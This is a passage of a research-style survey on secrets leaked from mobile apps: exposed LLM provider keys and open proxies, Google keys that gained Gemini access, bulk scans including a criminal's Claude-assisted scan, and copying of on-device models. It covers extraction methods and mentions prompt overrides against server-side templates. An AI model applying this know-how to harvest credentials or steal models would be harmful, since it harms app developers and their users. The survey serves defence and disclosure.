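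The study may also have missed some exposed apps, because 85 apps had defences that kept LLMKeyLens from reading their requests. The team could still read the traffic of 48 of the 59 apps whose only defence was to ignore the phone's proxy setting, but of only three of the 43 apps that combined several methods. Hiding the traffic makes an open server harder to find, but doesn't stop anyone who finds it from using it.

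### What had changed after three months

Gao and colleagues reported the problem to the developers of all 282 apps and repeated the original requests 90 days later. The paper's summary states that 28% of the apps had fixed the problem and 72% were still exploitable. Its detailed results support the first number only in part, and they contradict the second:

| Response to the repeated request | Fully exploitable apps | Apps with tokens | All apps |
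|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 27 | 51 | 78 (28%) |
| Answered as before | 36 | 30 | 66 (23%) |
| Server unreachable | 47 | 36 | 83 (29%) |
| Too many requests | 9 | 0 | 9 (3%) |
| Other server error | 27 | 19 | 46 (16%) |

The 72% includes every app that did not refuse the request. Only 66 of these apps, or 23% of the total, still gave an answer. The test cannot show whether anyone fixed the problem in the other 138, nearly half of all the apps. A developer may have shut down a server because of the warning or because the app was failing, and an error about too many requests may mean only that the account had used up its quota.

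The 28% also overstates how many developers responded. In 51 of those 78 apps, the server refused an expired token, as a properly designed system does without any warning from researchers. In the other 27, or 18% of the 146 fully exploitable apps, something had clearly changed. Fifteen provider keys no longer worked, and 12 open proxies had begun to require a credential. Developers may not have disabled all 15 keys themselves. Twelve were for OpenAI, which says it immediately disables any key it finds leaked inside an app in an app store.

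Exposed keys seem to have been easier to deal with than open proxies. Of the 36 fully exploitable apps that still answered, 31 used open proxies, so at most five of the 54 provider keys still gave a normal answer. Revoking a key takes one action at the provider, although the app then needs a new way to reach the model. An open proxy has no credential to revoke, so its developer has to add a check to the server, and any installed copy of the app that doesn't send the new credential will stop working.

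Of the 30 tokens that still worked after three months, 13 were fixed strings with no expiry and five were JWTs issued without an expiry date. Six had lifetimes of 100 days or more, including one from an app with over 100,000 ratings that was valid for 100 years. Five had expired, but the servers still accepted them. One of these apps issued tokens meant to last an hour, but its server accepted a token more than four months after it expired.

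The Android developers responded similarly. Many did not reply to Ibrahim and colleagues or considered the problem insignificant, but 16 apps later became more secure because either the developer had removed a hardcoded key or the app had new protection against tampering. Tamper protection does not change the server's design, so not all 16 apps are completely fixed.

### Who pays when someone misuses a key

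Anthropic compares an API key to a credit card number because anyone who obtains it can run up charges for its owner. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. Fees are non-refundable unless the law or the agreement provides otherwise, so a developer whose key is stolen cannot count on a refund.

Two posts on developer forums describe unauthorized charges on stolen API keys. *~$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key* reports that an automated scanner found the key in a small web app's JavaScript and spent about $2,200 in a short burst. The app's owner asked Google for a refund and noted that its staff had helped others in similar cases. In *API Access Blocked Due to Disputed Unauthorized Usage*, an account owner describes revoking a stolen OpenAI key at once, but the disputed charges left the account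 over its quota. The owner's own service then lost access to the model, which also affected paying customers. Each post gives only the owner's side, and neither key is known to have come from a mobile app, though a key stolen from one would be billed the same way.

The research papers give much larger figures. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Sysdig that stolen access to language models could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day, and an earlier study's estimate of $259 a day for a single app. The Sysdig figure came from an attack on a web framework, and is an estimate of what an attacker could spend, not what an ordinary app developer has lost. Neither mobile study measured the losses of the apps it examined, but Ibrahim and colleagues report one confirmed case. A developer who had overlooked their warning for several months wrote back after an attack had cost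 the app money, and shared the server logs.

In the hand-examined Android set, Ibrahim and colleagues bypassed the payment limits in 95 of the 115 apps that had them. When someone does this, the developer pays the provider for that person's questions and also loses the fee a customer would have paid.

According to OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety*, spending alerts do not stop requests, and a monthly limit blocks them only if the customer turns on strict enforcement. An enforced limit reduces the loss from a stolen key, but once it is reached, it blocks the developer's real users along with the thief. A stranger with the key can therefore take the app's AI features offline by using up the budget, much as a leaked map key can make an app's map stop working.

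An app that exposes a model key may also expose other credentials. Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) describes an AI chatbot on Google Play whose code contained both an OpenAI key and a private key for Google Cloud. The cloud key gave access to a project whose name referred to invoices, which Oversecured took to be the developer's billing system. Misuse of the OpenAI key could cost the developer money, but the cloud key might expose other people's data. Outsiders cannot check the example because Oversecured, which sells app scanning, did not name the app.

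### What the two studies ask providers to change

Both studies recommend keeping the provider key on a server, and OpenAI's guidance tells customers never to put a key in a mobile app. The phone needs only the model's answer, which the developer's server can fetch. An on-device model's weights, however, have to be on the phone for the model to run there.

Ibrahim and colleagues want providers to offer SDKs made for mobile apps. The SDK on the phone would accept only the user's question, while the server kept the key, the system prompt and the length limits. They also ask for documentation that shows Android developers how to connect to a model safely. They treat tamper protection as a supplement to these measures, because someone who controls the phone may be able to defeat it.

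Gao and colleagues ask providers to do three things:

- State clearly in their documentation that calling the model directly from an app is insecure.
- Publish working examples of a proxy that checks who is asking.
- Watch for keys that a large number of different devices use, and warn their owners.

OpenAI already warns developers. A warning alone is probably the least effective of the three measures, because developers learn what to avoid but don't get a working server. Example code would help more if it includes the check. A widely copied example without it would lead to more open proxies like the 92 in the iOS study.

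The third measure could catch an exposed key before anyone abuses it. A proxy sends its requests from a small number of servers, while requests using a key inside a popular app come from thousands of phones. A provider could notice this pattern as soon as the app had enough users.

OpenAI already lets customers restrict access to a list of internet addresses, and it rejects requests from anywhere else, even with a valid key. Users' phones change addresses, so a developer can use this restriction only by sending the app's requests through a proxy and listing the proxy's address. A copied key would then be useless to most thieves.

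OpenAI also recommends setting an expiry date for each key. When a hardcoded key expired, the app would break, which would at least force its developer to notice the problem. Anthropic automatically cancels keys that GitHub finds in public code, but its guidance does not mention a similar search of app stores.

Gao and colleagues also propose that Apple run tools like LLMKeyLens during its review of new apps. Apple could then stop a provider key from reaching the public, but it could not tell from a single review whether a token would still work months later. To test that, Apple would have to keep the token and try it again after its expiry date.

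A proxy can ask users to log in, but many small apps don't want to require an account. It can also screen requests through attestation, which checks that they come from a genuine app on a genuine device. Google's Play Integrity and App Check both support this. Someone using a genuine app may still want unlimited free answers, so the server also has to count each user's or device's usage.

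## Google API keys that gained access to Gemini

Developers who shipped an OpenAI key in an app went against OpenAI's guidance, but many who shipped a Google key were following Google's. Google issues keys for many services, including maps and video, and for over a decade it told developers that they could safely publish these keys. In 2026, security companies reported that some of the published keys also worked with Gemini, Google's family of language models.

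### How a map key became a Gemini credential

Every Google API key belongs to a project, which groups a customer's services and charges in Google Cloud. When an app requests a map, Google uses the key to identify which project to bill. Google treated the key as an identifier, like an account number. It instructed developers to paste the key into a page's HTML when adding a map to a website, and Firebase's security checklist stated that API keys are not secrets.

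That advice became unsafe when Google began to accept the same keys for Gemini, according to Leon in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes the TruffleHog scanner that Schmidt used. If a project's owner turned on the Gemini API, the project's existing keys could gain access to it without warning from Google.

Suppose Fernleaf, the invented plant app, shows nearby garden centres on a Google map. The developer put the map key in the app in 2023, as Google advised. In 2025 the developer turns on Gemini in the same project to test an internal tool, and uploads customer records for it to read. Anyone who extracts the map key from Fernleaf can now send requests to Gemini and find those records, although the developer has not changed the app since 2023.

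The key in the app stayed the same, but Google's servers now allowed it to do more. Decompiling the app or reviewing its source code would not reveal the change. Only a request to the server can, and the result shows only what the key can do on the day of the test. Any of the Google Maps keys that Wei and colleagues found in apps from 2021 or earlier, before Gemini existed, could have become more dangerous later without an app update.

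A copied model file has no such server-side settings, so its owner can't remotely change what it can do.

### Restrictions on a key

The owner of a Google key can restrict it in two ways. One is an API restriction, which lists the services that the key may call. If Fernleaf's key had been limited to maps, turning on Gemini would not have given the key access to it. But new keys were unrestricted by default, so they worked with every service turned on in the project. The console showed a warning about unauthorized use, but the developer had to act on it.

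An application restriction limits requests to certain sources, such as specific websites or internet addresses. For an Android app, Google checks the app's package name and the fingerprint of the certificate that signed it. This is weaker protection. Guardsquare (2026) warns that Google's server can't distinguish an imitation of the app's request from a real one.

Keys that Google's own tools create also need checking. According to Google Cloud's *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys*, a key created in Firebase works with 24 services, and someone who only hosts a website there will probably never use most of them.

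### The disclosure to Google

Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of about 700 terabytes of web pages, and found 2,863 working keys that also gave access to Gemini. Their owners included banks, security companies and Google itself. One key had been on the public website of a Google product since at least February 2023, and nothing on the page used AI. The researchers used this key to request a list of available models from Gemini and received it.

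Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on November 21, 2025. Four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. It reclassified the report as a bug on December 2, after the researchers sent examples from Google's own sites. By December 12 it had begun blocking the exposed keys from Gemini and promised to fix the underlying cause. Google was still working on that fix when the usual 90 days of confidentiality ended in February. Truffle Security published its findings on February 26, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI*.

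### Google keys in Android apps

Truffle Security had searched websites. Two other companies then looked at mobile apps, where Google's advice had also led developers to publish keys.

Quokka's *Hundreds of Thousands of Mobile Apps May Now Be Exposing AI Access* reports a scan of the latest 250,000 apps in the company's database. About 99,000 of them (39.5%) contained hardcoded Google keys. The scan found more than 35,000 different keys, so some must appear in several apps, like the Maps key that Wei and colleagues found in 53. A Google key in an app gives access to Gemini only if the key's project uses Gemini and no restriction blocks it. Quokka did not report testing whether the keys worked with Gemini, so the title goes well beyond the evidence.

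CloudSEK, which runs a search engine for security flaws in apps, did test the keys. Its report *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Top Android Apps Now Expose Gemini AI* covers the 10,000 Android apps with the most installs. CloudSEK found 32 keys that Gemini accepted, in 22 apps with more than 500 million installs in total. The published table lists only 21 of these apps and 31 of the keys. It includes Google Pay for Business, one of Google's own apps.

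| Company | Where it looked | What it found | Tested with Gemini? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truffle Security | Public web pages, November 2025 | 2,863 keys | Yes |
| Quokka | 250,000 mobile apps | Over 35,000 keys, in 39.5% of apps | No |
| CloudSEK | 10,000 most-installed Android apps | 32 keys in 22 apps | Yes |

The two app scans had very different results. If Google keys were as common in CloudSEK's sample as in Quokka's, about 3,950 of CloudSEK's apps would contain one, and the 22 apps with a key that opened Gemini would be about 0.6% of those. This comparison is rough because the samples differ, and popular apps may have more careful developers.

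CloudSEK's count is also probably lower than the number of keys that had ever been exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google API Keys Quietly Gain Access to Gemini on Android Devices* dates the report to April 8, about four months after Google began blocking leaked keys. Like Schmidt's test, CloudSEK's may have missed keys with an application restriction, which an attacker might be able to bypass.

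### What an exposed key could reach

Developers can upload files for Gemini to process, and can cache material they use often. According to Leon, an exposed key could give access to both. As with other leaked keys, its holder could also run up charges or use up the owner's quota.

Google rated the flaw as one that let someone read data in a single service. A copied map key did not by itself give someone control of the developer's servers, because Google Cloud uses a different credential, the service account key, for running a customer's systems. Of CloudSEK's 32 keys, 31 led to projects with no stored files at the time of the test.

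The exception was the key in ELSA Speak, an English-learning app with over 10 million installs. Gemini returned a list of audio files with their sizes and dates, and indicated that there were more. CloudSEK thinks these were recordings users made to have their pronunciation assessed. It does not report listening to any, so the evidence for their contents is the file type and the app's purpose.

Unexpected bills are the best-documented harm, though the evidence is self-reported by the key owners. CloudSEK describes three cases, all from public forums rather than its scan of apps. In one, a developer with a small educational app turned on Gemini for internal testing, and an attacker found an old, unrestricted key from the same project. The developer received an alert at $40 and within ten minutes had revoked every key and turned off Gemini. The bill still came to $15,400, because Google's billing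 reports ran about 30 hours behind and most of the spending had already happened.

The other two cases involved larger sums but are weaker evidence about published keys. A three-person team in Mexico that normally spent $180 a month was charged $82,314 in 48 hours after someone stole its key. A small Japanese company faced charges of about $128,000, even though it had kept its code private and limited access by IP address. Nobody knows how its key got out. The charges kept growing after the company paused the service. CloudSEK infers that Google was slow to stop requests, but late billing reports could also explain the growth.

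A delayed spending alert may arrive after most of the charges have been made, so revoking a key early limits the loss less than it seems to. Google also advises owners of a leaked Gemini key to disable it only after their application has switched to a new one. For a mobile app, this could leave the stolen key working for weeks.

### Google's changes to its keys

On May 7, 2026, the Gemini API began to block unrestricted keys that nobody had used for an extended period. From June 19 it rejected all unrestricted keys, according to Google's announcement to developers. This closed the route that Leon had described, in which an unrestricted map key gave access to Gemini. The map itself could keep working, because only the Gemini API rejected the key. Developers did not have to release a new version of an app to get this protection.

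Google is also replacing standard keys with authorization keys, or auth keys. A standard key only identifies the project to bill. An auth key is tied to a service account, an identity with its own permissions, and by default it works only with Gemini. Google can also quickly block an auth key that its systems detect as leaked. According to Google's *Using Gemini API keys*, every new key created from May 28 in AI Studio, Google's website for building with Gemini, is an auth key. Google scheduled the Gemini API to start rejecting all standard keys in September 2026.

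According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), these changes address the core problem, and anyone who creates a key in the Google Cloud console must now choose at least one API restriction.

A Gemini key is unsafe to publish even when the two types of key are separate. An auth key in an app is a hardcoded secret, just as an OpenAI key is, and Google tells developers never to put auth keys in production mobile or web apps. Firebase still says that developers generally don't need to keep keys for its own services secret, but warns them never to give a public key access to the Gemini Developer API.

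### How Firebase AI Logic keeps the key off the phone

Firebase AI Logic is a backend proxy that Google runs so developers don't have to run their own. The Gemini key stays on Google's servers and never reaches the phone (Firebase, 2026).

The app still contains a Firebase key, which identifies the developer's project. If the key alone were enough to get an answer, the Firebase server would be an open proxy like the 92 in the iOS study. Firebase uses a service called App Check to prevent this.

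App Check relies on attestation, in which a service such as Google's Play Integrity or Apple's App Attest checks, while the app is running, that the app is genuine, that nobody has tampered with the device, or both. If the check succeeds, the app receives a token and attaches it to its requests. When the developer enforces App Check, the Firebase server rejects any request without a valid token. Static analysis of the package can't recover a token, because none exists until a phone passes the check.

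The default tokens last between 30 minutes and seven days, according to Firebase's *Enable App Check enforcement*, and the app reuses them. Someone who captures one could therefore reuse it until it expires. An optional setting, replay protection, makes each token work only once, so the app has to get a new one for every request, which adds a short delay and sometimes a cost.

Firebase's release notes and its page on App Check show how the protection went from an option to a requirement:

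| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2 | Developers can turn on replay protection for AI Logic |
| July 7 | Firebase enforces App Check by default when a developer sets up AI Logic in its console |
| October 26 | AI Studio automatically adds AI Logic and App Check to the Android apps it generates with AI features |
| October 27 | Developers can postpone the automatic enforcement planned for November |
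| November 2 | Firebase enforces App Check for AI Logic in all projects, except where a developer has postponed it |

The October 26 change matters most for people who do not write their own code. Firebase (2026) announced in May that AI Studio could generate a complete Android app from a description, but integration with App Check was still to come. For about five months, the tool could produce Android apps without setting up App Check for them. A safe default in a tool that writes the app could prevent leaks as widely as Tappa's insecure sample code caused them.

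### What attestation cannot stop

App Check protects only requests that go through a service that enforces it. If a developer uses Firebase AI Logic but also leaves a Gemini key in the code, someone can extract the key and call Gemini directly. Firebase AI Logic works only with Google's models, so an app that uses another provider needs its own proxy.

The checks are only as reliable as the services that perform them. Firebase says App Check prevents "some, but not all" abuse of a developer's servers. Even a perfect check would not limit how many questions someone asks through the genuine app.

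Firebase's security checklist therefore recommends further limits on the server, such as requiring users to sign in, capping spending, and limiting how often each user can send a request. The default limit is 100 requests a minute per user, or 144,000 a day, so developers worried about cost should lower it.

The checklist also recommends keeping the system prompt on the server as a template. The app then sends only the template's ID and the user's input, and the developer can make the server reject everything else. This hides the prompt and makes it harder to use a plant app as a free general-purpose chatbot. A user may still manage that by typing instructions that override the template, so Firebase advises developers to check the input as well.

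Like revoking a hardcoded key, enforcing App Check breaks the AI features of older app versions released without it, because they can't send a valid token. Developers who need more time can switch enforcement off, but only until January 21, 2027, when Firebase will turn it on permanently.

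## Bulk scans of Android apps for secrets in 2026

Companies and universities ran all the searches for secrets described so far, and the largest covered 250,000 apps. Two more scans became public in 2026, each involving 1.8 million Android packages. Cybernews, a security news site with its own research team, ran one to measure how many apps expose secrets, and a suspected member of the criminal group ShinyHunters ran the other to find credentials for breaking into companies. The matching totals appear to be a coincidence, since the packages came from different sources and neither published account mentions the other scan.

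### Apps that advertise AI features

Cybernews searched 38,630 Android apps that explicitly claimed AI features, about 2% of the 1.8 million Google Play apps it started with. According to TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data*, 72% of the searched apps contained at least one hardcoded secret, and the researchers found 197,092 unique secrets.

TechRadar also gives an average of 5.1 secrets per affected app, but its other figures produce 5.1 only when dividing the total number of secrets by all 38,630 apps. Dividing by the roughly 27,800 apps that contained a secret gives 7.1. The true average for those apps would be higher still, because the total counts a secret only once even if it appears in several apps.

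TechRadar gives no figure for similar apps without AI features, so the 72% does not show that those features make an app less secure. Before chatbots became common in apps, over half of 30,000 apps in an earlier Cybernews scan leaked secrets, according to BetaNews' *Thousands of Android apps leak hard-coded secrets* (2022). The share may have risen because of the AI features, because of changes in Android apps generally, or because Cybernews counted different things.

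### What Cybernews counted as a secret

More than 81% of the unique secrets, or about 160,000, concerned Google Cloud. They included project identifiers, API keys, Firebase databases and storage buckets, which are named containers for files on Google's servers. Many of these items are not credentials:

| Item found in an app | Does it give access by itself? |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud project identifier | No, it only names the project |
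| Address of a storage bucket | Only if the bucket is open to everyone |
| Address of a Firebase database | Only if the database has no access rules |
| Google API key | It depends on the project's services and the key's restrictions |
| Secret key for Stripe, a payment service | Yes |
| Language-model provider key | Yes |

An Android app that uses Firebase normally contains a project identifier, an API key, and the addresses of any database and bucket it uses. Even a correctly configured app could therefore add three or four items to Cybernews's total. The 72% partly reflects how many AI apps use Google's services, and TechRadar does not break down the 160,000 items in enough detail to separate the credentials from the rest.

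Even strings that look like credentials often don't work. When Schmidt tested suspected credentials with their issuers, 96% failed. Cybernews's total is therefore best read as a count of possible secrets worth checking.

### Abandoned storage and open databases

Cybernews found 26,424 Google Cloud addresses in the apps. About two thirds of these supposed secrets (roughly 17,600) pointed to infrastructure that no longer existed. Another 8,545 pointed to storage buckets that still existed but required authentication. Only a few hundred buckets were open to anyone.

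Those few hundred may have exposed more than 200 million files totaling nearly 730 terabytes, an average of about 3.7 megabytes per file. TechRadar describes the files as user data, but the amount of private material could be smaller because developers may leave some buckets open on purpose, for example to hold artwork that every user sees.

The researchers also found 285 Firebase databases without any authentication, which exposed at least 1.1 gigabytes of user data. About 120 of them (42%) contained tables labelled as proof of concept, which people sometimes add to show that they can write to an open database. Both security researchers and criminals do this, so the label alone does not prove a theft. Some databases also had administrator accounts with email addresses typical of attackers, which is stronger evidence of a hostile intruder. Many remained open afterwards.

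The traces show that outsiders reached the databases before Cybernews did, but not how they found the addresses. An address in an app may also appear on the developer's website, or someone may guess it.

Like the open proxies in the iOS study, an open database has no credential to revoke, so the developer has to add access rules on the server.

### Few keys for language models

The Cybernews scan found only "a small number" of keys for OpenAI, Gemini and Claude, according to TechRadar, even though every app in the sample claimed AI features.

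LM-Scout found hardcoded provider keys in 65 of 2,950 apps, or 2.2%. At the same rate, about 850 of the apps that Cybernews searched would contain one. If each of those apps had a different key, the keys would still make up less than 0.5% of the 197,092 secrets. Infrastructure credentials and addresses would far outnumber model keys even if Cybernews had missed several model keys for each one it found.

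The scan could have missed encrypted keys and keys that apps download after launch. SecurityWeek reports that some Google keys now give access to Gemini, and a scan that sorts keys by format may count these as ordinary Google Cloud keys.

TechRadar says a leaked model key would typically let an attacker send new requests but not read earlier conversations. That makes it less dangerous to an app's users than an open storage bucket containing their photographs. Google keys that give access to Gemini can be an exception, because they may also expose uploaded files. The Stripe secret keys were among the most serious finds, because they could give an attacker full control of a developer's payment system.

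### A scan by a suspected ShinyHunters member

Researchers had long warned that criminals could search app stores in bulk for credentials, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes someone who did. Anthropic released the report on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The report covers misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

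Anthropic suspects several people of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it unless they pay. One of them, a French speaker whom Anthropic identifies only by online aliases, downloaded 1.8 million distinct Android packages from more than one app store, decompiled them all and searched them for hardcoded secrets. Cybernews had started from a similar number of packages but searched only about 2% as many.

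The two scans also differed in what happened to the credentials they found. A researcher has reason to avoid using a stranger's credentials, but members of the criminal group tested theirs because working ones could be used or sold. Anthropic describes the operator's results as verified and says they fell into more than 100 types.

Anthropic does not say how many working credentials the scan produced. If they were as common as in Schmidt's Android apps, 1.9% of which contained one, about 35,000 of the 1.8 million packages would have had one. This estimate is rough because the operator's packages may have included several versions of the same app. Old versions can contain working credentials that developers later deleted from the app but never revoked.

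It is also unclear how much Claude contributed to the app scan. In 2022, Cybernews searched 30,000 apps in about a month with what its researcher called "mediocre infrastructure", so bulk scanning did not depend on language models. Anthropic argues that AI has changed how much labour an attack requires, while the methods remain familiar. It says members of the group often did not understand the systems they had entered and left Claude to work out where the valuable data was.

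This could matter a great deal to small developers. A credential from an obscure app may once have been safe in practice because nobody wanted to spend days learning how one small company's systems worked. If software can do that work with little human effort, thieves have less reason to ignore such credentials.

### What the credentials were used for

The operator used the credentials to break into companies. The same person was also collecting stolen access tokens for GitHub, where many companies keep their source code. Anthropic says the app credentials and GitHub tokens together provided the first way in for most of the confirmed breaches it links to this operator. It does not give separate counts for the two sources, so nobody outside the investigation can tell how many breaches began with a mobile app.

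Anthropic describes the damage mainly for the group as a whole. In one of the most serious cases, members took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. They posted the data publicly online to pressure the company to pay. At an airline, they gained access to systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Another member broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers.

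These cases involved credentials that give access to a company's own systems, and they are much worse than an unexpected bill for map requests. They also show that revocation can come too late. In one case, attackers used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours. A developer who learned of the leak the next day could still revoke the token, but the attackers would already have had access.

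The other limit is that an attacker can use a credential to create new ones, as members of the group did to keep their access if the original was revoked. Revoking a leaked cloud key may therefore not remove someone who has already used it. The developer also has to find and revoke whatever the intruder created.

### Stolen model keys in attacks

Members of the group also stole keys for AI services during their break-ins. Anthropic says these keys came from its customers' systems and that nobody broke into its own. It does not say that the app scan found any AI service keys. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The operator of the app scan used stolen access to keep working on an online shop that sold stolen payment cards.

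Criminals search mobile apps, among other sources, for AI provider API keys. Anthropic lists mobile install files among the places where customers accidentally expose keys, alongside public code, websites and chatbots. Thieves sell the keys through brokers to businesses that resell cheap access to AI models, and those businesses replace each key when it stops working.

According to Anthropic, a stolen model key is valuable to a criminal in three ways:

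- The thief can sell it.
- The thief can run attacks on an AI service at the owner's expense.
- The provider's records attribute the activity to the owner.

The studies of mobile apps dealt mostly with the cost to the developer. The false attribution is another risk, because a provider that detects an attack may at first mistake the developer for the attacker. In a separate case, a political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed their own requests with those of the legitimate owners. Anthropic advises companies to protect AI keys as seriously as the credentials for their live systems.

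### The response and the evidence

Anthropic banned the accounts it connected with the group and added measures to detect similar misuse. It also contacted government authorities, other companies and the victims. Banning an account does not disable credentials its user has already collected from apps.

Dutch police later arrested a suspected member of ShinyHunters. *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the FBI has tied the group to over 140 breaches and at least $70 million in extortion payments. Another arrest followed in October, after the group had taken over the FBI's recruitment site and stolen data about nearly all FBI employees, according to *FBI touts another ShinyHunters arrest in response to data breach* (Greig, 2026). These figures cover all of the group's activity, so they do not measure the losses that began with an app.

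Only Anthropic has provided evidence for the app scan. The company could observe the operator's use of Claude directly, which is better evidence than traces left in a database. But it has an interest in showing that it catches misuse, and it has not published enough for outsiders to check the number of packages or their role in the breaches.

### Model files

Neither TechRadar nor Anthropic mentions anyone taking a model file from an app. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because people searching for hardcoded credentials have no reason to report a model. Anyone who downloads 1.8 million packages also receives every model file bundled in them.

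Extortionists have a clear reason to prefer credentials, because a working cloud credential may lead to customer records that a company will pay to keep private. The file that lets Fernleaf recognise plants would give them a plant classifier, which may be useful to a competitor but is of little use for extortion.

Anthropic does report model theft by imitation. It accuses several Chinese AI companies of collecting Claude's answers in bulk to train their own models, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. The services that sold these companies access to Claude relied on fake accounts, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys.

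Anthropic does not trace any of the keys in these campaigns to a mobile app. Revoking a stolen key would stop anyone from using it to collect more answers, but the imitator would keep those already collected.

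## Model files copied from Android apps

The criminals known to have searched app packages in bulk were looking for credentials. Researchers have also copied the models, and their counts begin in 2018. The most detailed study, *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020; presented at a security conference in 2021), covers how many Android apps protect their models, how well the protection works, and what a stolen model is worth.

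### The first count, in 2018

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, searched the 500 most downloaded free apps in each of 33 Google Play categories for apps that use deep learning (neural networks with many layers). They found 166 in June 2018 and 211 in September. The 211 made up 1.3% of the apps but 11.9% of the downloads.

The team copied 176 models from 71 of these apps. The other apps probably hid their models well or downloaded them after installation. The team could analyse only 98 of the 176 models, because the rest were encrypted or in proprietary formats.

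Most of the copied models were small vision models. The median file was 1.6 MB, compared with about 16 MB for MobileNet, a network that Google designed for phones. Nearly 88% were convolutional networks, which suit images, and about 8% were recurrent networks, which apps used for text and speech. Of the 211 apps, 97 used deep learning to beautify photographs, 52 to detect faces and 18 to recognise speech. A language model with one billion weights is about 300 times larger than the median file, so findings about these models may not hold for language models.

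Few developers had protected their files. Of the 120 models the team could check, 23 were encrypted or in a custom format that the usual software could not read. Developers had only obfuscated another 24, by removing descriptive text such as layer names. This makes a model harder to understand, but anyone with the file can still run it.

### How Sun and colleagues found models

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 apps, most from the Chinese stores Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant and the rest from Google Play. They built a static analysis tool, ModelXRay, to find the apps with on-device models.

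ModelXRay unpacks each app and searches its native libraries for words associated with machine-learning frameworks, the software that loads and runs a model. It then looks for model files by name and folder. Names alone are unreliable, because 24 of 100 apps checked by hand followed no clear naming convention. To avoid false alarms, the tool ignores files of 8 KB or less, files with unlikely extensions such as those for images, and apps without a machine-learning library.

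ModelXRay detects encryption by measuring a file's entropy, which is how unpredictable its bytes are. If *p* is the share of the file that each possible byte value makes up, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all 256 values. It reaches its maximum of 8 when every value is equally common. Encrypted data looks random, so its entropy is very close to 8, while most unencrypted models in the study scored between 3.5 and 7.5. ModelXRay treats a file as encrypted if it scores above 7.99, after ruling out compressed files, which also score high.

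The tool found 1,468 apps with on-device models, about 3% of the total. In 602 of them (41%), the models had no encryption, so anyone could copy them by downloading and unpacking the app. Another 109 apps had a machine-learning library but no model, which suggests that they download the model later.

The 41% mainly describes Chinese apps, because 77% of the apps with models came from 360 Mobile Assistant. Apps on Google Play were much less likely to encrypt their models:

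| Store | Apps examined | Apps with on-device models | Share of those with encrypted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 12,711 | 178 | 26% |
| Tencent My App | 2,192 | 159 | 59% |
| 360 Mobile Assistant | 31,850 | 1,131 | 66% |

The difference may come partly from where developers got their models. Many of the apps used software from SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells face recognition to other developers, and 79% of those apps had encrypted models, compared with around 20% of apps built on TensorFlow, Google's general framework. A company that sells the same model to hundreds of customers has more reason to protect it than a developer who uses it in one app.

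ModelXRay also made more mistakes than the paper's main figures show. The paper reports that the tool missed 6.8% of machine-learning apps, but it missed 30 of 219, or 13.7%. It wrongly flagged no apps in that test and three of 100 in a later check. When another team tested it on 304 popular apps, it wrongly flagged 13.8% of those without machine learning.

### Recovering encrypted models

An app has to decrypt a model before running it, so the team's second tool, ModelXtractor, used dynamic analysis to look for the decrypted copy in the phone's memory. The team kept the tool simple to represent what someone knowledgeable but not highly skilled could do, and allowed two hours for each app.

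According to the paper, this recovered models from 66% of the apps that protected them. The detailed results support a narrower claim:

| Group of apps | Number |
|---|---|
| Apps classified as having encrypted models | 866 |
| Apps the team tried | 82 |
| Apps in which the team got the model to run | 29 |
| Apps from which it recovered a model | 18 |

The 18 apps are 62% of the 29, not 66%, and 22% of the 82. Many of the 53 apps outside the 29 were banking or loan apps that would not start the model without a local phone number or bank account. This stopped the test before the encryption mattered, so the results do not show how many of the 53 models could have been copied. The team also chose the Chinese apps for their popularity and variety, so the 29 are not a random sample.

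Still, the 18 recovered models matched those in 347 apps, about 40% of all the apps with encrypted models, because developers often bought the same model from the same supplier. One model, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, was in 81 apps.

Extra encryption did not help much. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into one file and encrypted that file again. The team still recovered the models, because the app had to undo every layer before using them.

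Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies and heard from five. One had not known its models could leak, and another had not realised what a leak might lead to. Two had no practical way to protect their models, and one of these was waiting for better hardware support. The fifth already encrypted its models and began working on stronger protection.

### Estimating what a stolen model costs

The study estimates that someone who steals a model could save $772,040 in development costs. The calculation imagines a team building a face-recognition model from scratch:

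| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling the training images | 750,000 images at $0.012 each | $9,000 |
| Salaries | Five engineers for one year at $145,000 each | $725,000 |
| Computing and storage | One rented machine running all year, with 305 GB of images | $38,040 |

Salaries make up 94% of the total, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the size of the team and how long it works. Two engineers working for six months would cost $145,000. Labelling could also cost far more, up to $630,000 at the highest price the study quotes, $0.84 per item. Sun and colleagues call their financial analysis subjective and say they lacked companies' real figures.

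The estimate also measures what the thief saves, not what the owner loses. The owner still has the model and loses money only if the copy takes away customers or forces prices down. The study's licence prices give a better idea of that loss. Face++, another seller of face recognition, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for an offline licence for any number of devices, and $10,000 for a package for up to 10,000 devices. A seller would lose $1 million if it lost 100 customers paying $10,000 each, or five paying $200,000 each. The paper's claim that losses can reach millions is therefore plausible for a company that sells models, but much less so for a small developer with one app.

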